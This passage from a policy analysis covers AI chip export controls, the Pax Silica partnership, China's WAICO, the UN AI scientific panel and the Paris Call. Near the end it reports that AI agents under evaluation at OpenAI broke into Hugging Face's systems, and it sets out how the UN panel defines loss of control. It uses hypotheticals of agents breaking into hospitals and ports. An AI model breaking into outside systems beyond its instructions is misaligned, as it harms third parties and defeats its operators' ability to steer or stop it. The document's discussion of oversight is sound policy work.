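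The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to recommend TikTok videos, but someone would have to check that it wasn't also using the chips to train a language model. The same monitoring problem makes a treaty on AI training hard to verify.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for AI chips, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". There is public evidence of this risk for Malaysia, such as the gap between its trade records and China's. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, because it is not among the unusually large importers that the National Law Review names, and the rule's summary gives no country-by-country evidence. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports,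 according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Singaporean ministry therefore now needs a US licence to import chips for its own data centre, while Amazon can import them to a site in Singapore without one.

American officials cannot directly observe what happens in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, so they need the supplier to ask questions, the operator to answer honestly, and the host government to help when something looks wrong. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which should help. The US government has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under its export rules.

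The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is shaky. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power to regulate such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered renting. This could alarm foreign companies that relied on the earlier advice, and BIS needs those companies' records.

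### What the Pax Silica partners promised

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington in December 2025. Its organiser, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. Eight countries attended, and all but the UAE and the Netherlands signed the founding declaration, according to *Pax Silica*, a report by the South Korean public broadcaster KBS World. VOA (2026) lists only five founding partners, leaving out Britain. The UAE, India and Qatar have since joined.

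| Partner | Main contribution | Group under the Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Close ally |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Close ally |
| United Kingdom | Chip design and AI research | Close ally |
| Australia | Minerals | Close ally |
| India | Engineers, a large market | Middle |
| Israel | Chip design, cybersecurity | Middle |
| Singapore | Factories for chips and chipmaking machines | Middle |
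| UAE | Capital and energy | Middle |
| Qatar | Capital, natural gas, helium for chip factories | Middle |

Five of the nine countries had been in Biden's middle group, and not all of them had become safer places for chips within two years. Washington was now choosing partners by what they could supply, and Qatar can supply helium.

The nine partners and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to little. They agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. Under the declaration, a technology is sensitive if it could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its misuse could seriously threaten the signers' security. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies, networks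 and digital platforms behind AI supply chains. The declaration lists no products and names no adversary, so two signers could accept all of it and still disagree about whether to sell China a ten-year-old lithography machine.

The details are left to working groups. The State Department lists five proposed ones:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
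- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains
- AI security and resilience

The third would be a good place for the partners to compare their dependence on foreign suppliers. The Americans insist on the term "super intelligence", so a footnote explains that for some participants it refers to artificial intelligence. A similar footnote could have helped Washington and Beijing in September.

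The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not guarantee access to chips. Signing it does not protect a country from American export rules either, as Israel soon found. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, welcomed the agreement as a step towards "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Four days later, the November rule took effect. Under it, a factory that makes an advanced chip for an unapproved designer must presume that the chip is subject to strict controls. Designers from certain trusted countries and Taiwan can avoid this by qualifying as "authorized", but Israeli designers cannot. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already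 approved. It also notes that chips for the UAE again need a licence unless everyone involved in the sale has prior approval.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the declaration in general terms, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and ideological divisions. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country. Both statements are hard to test because the declaration commits its signers only to "cooperation on the enforcement" of their own policies, and those policies differ. The UAE and Singapore both do a lot of business with China.

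The most important absentees are Taiwan, which makes chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines used to produce them. A News reports that Helberg told the Financial Times he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, but no confirmation had emerged by early December.

### Who would suffer more from a supply shock

Members of a partnership built on supply chains need a rough idea of which countries could harm others by disrupting supplies. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. The estimate comes from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These tables are useful because most companies buy chips inside other products.

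Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic parts, and the parts company spends 30% of its own revenue on chips. The carmaker's exposure is then 1% + (10% × 30%) = 4%, four times its direct spending on chips. Economists usually do this calculation for a whole economy at once. If the matrix A holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, A² holds the purchases one step further back, and the sum I + A + A² + … gives everything an industry needs, directly or indirectly. Epoch traced chips through tables of these purchases, then modelled a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling.

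The result probably stems largely from China's role in assembling the world's electronics. If so, Americans would bear some of the losses too, since they buy many of the finished phones and laptops. Input–output models also usually assume that companies keep buying the same things in the same proportions, so they account poorly for stockpiles and substitutes. The estimate is a reasonable guide to which economy would have to adjust more, but it is a poor guide to how a confrontation would end, because a government that cares more about the dispute may accept a larger loss, even if its country is 2.7 times as exposed.

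The United States also depends on China for some of what it needs to make chips. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on machines and materials. Only about 1% of that goes to suppliers with headquarters in China, but about 5% goes to goods made there, according to Xataka's *EEUU depende de China para fabricar chips más de lo que reconoce*. Spending is a bad measure of the risk, because a factory may be unable to run without a material that costs it very little.

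Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Xataka's more detailed figures show that 90% is China's share of processing, while its share of mining is about 69%. The difference matters to Pax Silica because a new Australian mine would not help much if the ore still had to go to China for processing.

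AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends a wider range of suppliers, backup sources that chipmakers have tested in advance, and mineral reserves. A partnership could organise all three. There may be little time to do so, because the trade truce that has steadied relations with Beijing since October 2025 expires in January, and Miller, in *The chip war’s next battleground*, expects the next contest to be mainly over supply chains. Neither the declaration nor the summary of the November rule cites Epoch's estimate, and nothing public shows that officials used it.

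### Fixed lists and negotiated membership

Decisions about the export list and about Pax Silica membership require different evidence. BIS needs to know what happens to chips after they reach a country, which it can judge from shipping records, smuggling cases and the quality of local enforcement. For Pax Silica, the State Department needs to know what the country can supply. Singapore's two results in two days may be consistent, because a valuable supplier can also be a place where chips are diverted.

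The approaches also differ in how they treat a partner that does business with China. The Diffusion rule gave the UAE the same basic allowance as a country with no Chinese business, so cutting ties with China would not by itself have brought it more chips. In negotiations, Washington could make specific demands, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. The November rule falls between the two, since a Malaysian data centre may serve both American and Chinese customers if the Chinese share stays below the threshold or has a licence.

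Partners have had little chance to contest American assessments. BIS invited comments on the Diffusion rule and is accepting them on the November rule until January 19, 2027, two months after that rule took effect. The rule's summary explains how the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list of five, but not how a country can be removed. A government invited to join Pax Silica has more freedom, since it can negotiate the text or hold back, as the UAE and the Netherlands did in 2025. But the declaration gives members no way to appeal when BIS restricts them.

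One argument for worldwide country groups is that, without them, Chinese demand moved to Southeast Asia, and restrictions on five countries may just move it to a sixth. A rule covering every country would prevent this. Another is that published limits let an investor in Poland plan ahead, whereas under the present system a country's access depends partly on whether it has something Washington wants. These are good arguments for worldwide coverage but weaker ones for the limits themselves, which would have rationed chips to about 120 countries because of a problem concentrated in a few.

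The main argument for partnership is scale. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China combines a protected home market with enormous production capacity, and that the United States can match this only as part of a coalition. Common security standards for AI equipment would give allied companies a market outside China large enough to justify new factories. But such a market depends on partners buying American technology with confidence, and Singapore and Israel have just had a reason to hesitate.

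Some critics think export controls are self-defeating no matter how Washington sorts its partners. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if US chip companies first lost 10% of their Chinese revenue and eventually all of it. Much of the lost business could go to competitors in Europe, Asia and China, leaving American companies with less money for research. However, the model assumes that Washington will gradually extend its controls to every kind of semiconductor, whereas the H200 decision loosened them. It also assumes that the United States does not use its power to restrict foreign products made with American technology, a power it has already used against Huawei.

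Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports the related finding that the restrictions benefited Chinese companies. This is plausible, since a Chinese toolmaker can win customers more easily when its American competitors can't sell to them. It is also compatible with Epoch's forecast that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia. The controls may hold China back now but make it less dependent later. If so, a government's view of them will depend on how much it thinks the next few years matter.

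BIS could keep its list but make it fairer by telling each country what evidence put it there and what would get it removed. Malaysia's new disclosure rule would make this fairly easy to try. If exporters report sending 20,000 H100s to Malaysian data centres, those sites should draw about 30 MW when the chips are busy. If they draw only 10 MW, the Malaysian government could ask their owners to explain the gap. If the figures match, it could send them to Washington as evidence, which would be stronger than a diplomatic protest.

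## International bodies for countries with different AI policies

Several international bodies exist for governments that will not adopt a single set of AI rules but still want to deal with each other. One is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia became founding members in July 2026. All three are on the US list of countries that need licences for American AI chips, and none has a vote on which countries are listed, though Malaysia can send the US government evidence about its data centres. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, and France has gathered a smaller group of governments and companies to support a declaration called the Paris Call.

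### What each body does

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of that month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

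SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the WAICO agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Any state can join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO is meant to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. In early August it had not settled its leadership. SESEC relays a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The population estimate looks generous, because ordinary figures add up to about 40% of the world's people. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

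At the same time, Chinese President Xi Jinping announced that over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, open cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and promote its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These promises are China's, so they don't depend on WAICO's Council.

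In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who review existing research and publish an annual report and shorter briefs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

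On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Neither UN body could provide that oversight under its present terms. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

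The Paris Call came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held on November 9, partly by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and make sure they can interrupt them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, but none of these commitments is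 legally binding.

| | WAICO | UN panel and dialogue | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 37 states by the end of July | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 UN members can join the dialogue | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups |
| Purpose | Spread access to AI, especially in developing countries | Assess the evidence and discuss cooperation | Test advanced models and share warnings |
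| Obligations | No common AI rules, on SESEC's account | None for states | Voluntary promises |
| Source of evidence | Members' policy exchanges and joint research | Existing research | Developers' disclosures and outside tests |
| Power to act | The Council can create working groups and run programmes | The panel can publish, and the dialogue can discuss | None of its own; each signer acts for itself |

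None of the three can stop a developer from training or releasing a model. WAICO comes closest to a conventional international organisation, though its programmes are mostly about spreading technology. The Paris Call deals most directly with dangerous models, but it has no staff to follow up on its promises.

### Two blocs or several memberships

These events could mean that the world is splitting in two. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes a version of this split, with a Chinese-led path based on open-source models and development, and an American-led path based on export controls. If so, we would expect few countries to belong to groups on both sides.

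The table below covers eight countries. The first column refers to the closing statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, and the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists its signatories. The last column refers to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership. The table has no column for the UN bodies because all eight countries are UN members.

| Country | Paris summit statement, 2025 | WAICO | Paris Call, 2026 | Pax Silica |
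|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | No | Yes |

Seven of the eight signed the 2025 statement, but none belongs to more than one of the three newer groups. Across the full membership lists, none of the 16 countries that belong to Pax Silica or were among the first to sign the Paris Call is in WAICO. WAICO includes 37 of the UN's 193 members, so 16 countries chosen at random would include about three WAICO members on average (16 × 37/193 ≈ 3.1). The chance of including none would be about 3%, so coincidence is not a good explanation for the lack of overlap.

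A country's wealth may explain its choice of group better than its loyalty to Washington or Beijing. WAICO mainly offers training and technology, which Norway and Japan hardly need, while Pax Silica chooses countries for the minerals, money or factories they can supply. Countries might therefore have sorted themselves in much the same way without any rivalry between the United States and China. Countries outside WAICO are also hard to describe as a single bloc, since Pax Silica and the Paris Call have no members in common, although both groups are so small that this could easily be chance. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, together with China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, but neither has joined WAICO.

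Memberships overlap only in the looser arrangements. Nine of WAICO's 37 members, including China, signed the 2025 statement alongside France, Japan and Canada. Relations have probably worsened since then, and a general statement is probably also easier to sign than an agreement that creates an organisation. The table therefore supports a modest version of the bloc theory, in which states join selective groups on one side or another but still meet everyone else at the UN.

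A "no" in the table can also mean different things. Japan, Britain, Sierra Leone and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in Macron's meeting without signing the Call, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. China is not on the list of participants, but it would get the same "no" as Britain, which helped discuss the text. Press reports can also get the "yes" entries wrong. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the countries that endorsed the Call, while the other lists of signers leave it out.

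Membership is also weak evidence of what governments do. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are in WAICO and Singapore is in Pax Silica, but the United States requires chip licences for all four. Serbia is a founding member of WAICO and also a candidate to join the European Union, where it would have to apply the EU's AI Act. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO, and a Chinese company helped build the country's national model. The company's involvement is stronger evidence of where Kazakhstan gets its technology than membership is.

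### Shared forms and shared tests

Governments can manage some of their differences on AI without changing their laws by agreeing on shared paperwork, such as a common incident form. Suppose a Canadian company finds that its AI agent has broken into hospital networks in Finland and Indonesia. The company could use the form to report the same facts to all three governments at once. Finnish officials might open a case under European law, while Indonesian officials might only tell the hospital how to repair its systems.

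A common form would also make incidents easier to count. If one country records every attempted break-in and another records only those that cause damage, the first will appear to have far more dangerous AI because its definition of an incident is broader.

According to ABC Color, the signers of the Paris Call have promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to consider a special mechanism for international cooperation. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies already has a common reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima framework. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* reports that the group's ministers reaffirmed their support for the framework as a way to coordinate how countries assess and reduce AI risks. The G7 includes France, where the AI Act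 applies, and the United States, which relies mostly on voluntary measures, so a common reporting format can evidently win support from countries with quite different legal systems.

Countries that share a test need to agree on more than the task. Suppose testing institutes in Canada and Japan both check whether a model can break into a simulated power company, and the model succeeds in 20% of attempts. If the Canadian institute gives the model one attempt, it will probably report a failure. If the Japanese institute gives it ten independent attempts, the model has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). The two governments would then probably disagree about whether the model is dangerous. A useful standard would also set the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how long it may run.

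The Paris Call's signers plan to build on the work of an existing international network for evaluating advanced AI. They want the tests to cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They have agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A small country could then compare models without paying for its own laboratory. But the results it would most want, such as how much a model could help someone attack a hospital, are likely to be sensitive. Governments would also need a confidential repository and have to decide who may read it.

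Countries can use the same tests without agreeing on how to act on the results. After the meeting, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan could therefore contribute to the technical work even though it did not sign.

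A common format does not oblige anyone to fill it in. No Chinese company signed the Paris Call. Neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. China's own rules might produce similar reports, but someone would have to compare the two sets of forms field by field. Negotiators would have to do the same for the incident channel that the United States and China have promised each other.

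### How evidence passes through the UN panel

The other way to manage different laws is to give every government access to a body of evidence that none of them controls. The UN panel is the most developed attempt at this, and the General Assembly designed the panel's selection rules to keep any one power from dominating it.

The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General only has to give those nominations "due consideration". Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer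 scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The experts come from 37 countries, as Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Each country can have at most two members, so three countries have two and the other 34 have one. The United States and China can hold at most 10% of the seats between them, although they have the great majority of the world's AI computing power. The limit protects the panel's independence, but it makes it likely that few members have worked inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

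A UN office runs the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the office does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The panel may be less independent in its funding. The resolution tells the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute. Donations must be public, but a company could still help pay for a body that assesses its products.

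The resolution asks the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, but gives it no power to order a company to hand over test results or a government to declare its chips. This limits the figures on computing power in the panel's first report, published on July 1, which cover only the 500 largest known AI clusters. The report found that in 2025 the United States had 75% of those clusters' computing power, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%.

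These shares count only known clusters. If China had unknown clusters with as much computing power as its known ones, its share would rise to 26% (30/115) and the American share would fall to 65%. The panel has no inspectors, so it couldn't check whether such clusters exist. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's full sentence but also gives the figures as shares of "global AI computing capacity", which the panel did not measure. A delegate who read only that article might propose a limit on national computing power with more confidence than the evidence allows.

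The UN sent the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report to all 193 member states five days before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The panel's *Preliminary Report* web page offers the executive summary in the six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. At each Dialogue, the panel presents its annual report, the participants discuss it along with other subjects, and two co-chairs write a summary of the meeting. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own, it does not commit any government.

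After the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs must hold formal consultations among governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, taking the earlier summaries into account. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. By then, a finding from the July 2026 report will be more than a year old and will have reached negotiators through a summary of a discussion. In the same review, the governments that the panel informs can also decide whether it continues.

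The panel does have quicker ways to be heard. Its co-chairs can address the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it can publish briefs at any time. It published the first on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It found that the victims of such an incident could be in other organisations or countries. It did not predict that a severe loss of control would follow.

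In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The United States and China have yet to publish a definition for their own incident channel and could use this one, but they would have to decide whether it requires all three abilities to fail or only one. For example, an agent that breaks into a port against its instructions but shuts down when told to would count only if one failure is enough, because its operators failed to steer it but could still stop it.

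OpenAI and Hugging Face, which have the best records of the incident, later signed the Paris Call and so joined a group that has promised to share warnings. The international panel that assessed the incident had no right to see those records. Bengio informally connects the panel with the group, since he took part in Macron's meeting and LawZero, a research organisation he founded, also signed the Call. Such personal links may carry evidence faster than the official route, but they also make the rules on disclosing conflicts of interest more important.

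### Whom to include

Supporters of universal bodies can argue that AI affects countries that have no part in building it. A model from California or Hangzhou can disrupt a bank in Lagos, and only the UN gives Nigeria a guaranteed seat in the discussion. Guterres made this argument at WAICO's launch, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Many governments also lack the experts to evaluate advanced models, so a free assessment from a body they helped appoint is valuable to them. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) considered it a real achievement that the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote when consensus was rare.

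However, 193 governments can usually agree quickly only on things that require little of them. The General Assembly decided to create the panel in September 2024, and the first report appeared 21 months later. The panel includes only findings with broad scientific support, which makes it credible but cautious. The panel itself warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It also excludes military AI, including some of the most dangerous uses, although few governments would probably have accepted the panel otherwise.

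Small groups can move faster and include the companies that control the models. Macron's meeting followed up on contacts made at the G7 summit on June 17, and the Paris Call came less than five months after that summit. If OpenAI and Anthropic actually let outside experts test their models and publish comparable results, the tests would produce evidence that the UN panel cannot obtain, and they would not need permission from the US or Chinese government. Other countries could use the results without signing an agreement.

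Critics doubt that the companies will do what they promised. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow up. The United States and China, whose governments have the most power over AI companies, have not signed. Libnanews notes that the French government's announcement sets no timetable or penalties. The Call still has some value as a public promise, because a company that refuses an outside test will now have to explain why. It would be worth much more if the signers published the testers' names and the test dates.

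China's case for WAICO starts from a different problem, the unequal distribution of AI resources. By the panel's figures, countries other than the United States and China have only a tenth of the computing power of known clusters. To a country with hardly any AI chips or engineers, rules about the most advanced models can seem like other countries' concern, and a working flood warning is more immediately useful. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' calls to close this gap. The Paris Call offers these countries little. WAICO's emphasis also fits the study of 714 policy documents, which listed agriculture and healthcare among the easier fields for cooperation.

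The help is modest so far. If all 5,000 training places over five years went to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year, and the offer is open to developing countries in general. The larger worry is dependence on China. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether its open structure will produce real variety or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. A service that matches buyers with suppliers could help poor countries find what they need, but it could also become a sales channel for Chinese companies. The worry about dependence is fair, but American export promotion carries the same risk for its customers.

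The G20 might be a compromise. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI near the top of the agenda, according to Libnanews. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and France are all members, so most of the important governments could discuss a common incident form there. Kazakhstan and most of WAICO's other members would still be left out, and the G20 has no more power to compel a developer than the UN does.

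WAICO's members could find out fairly soon how much choice of supplier it gives them. If Kenya asked the matching service for a Swahili language model, for example, it could see whether offers came from India, France and Brazil as well as China, and whether it would be free to move the model to another supplier's chips later.
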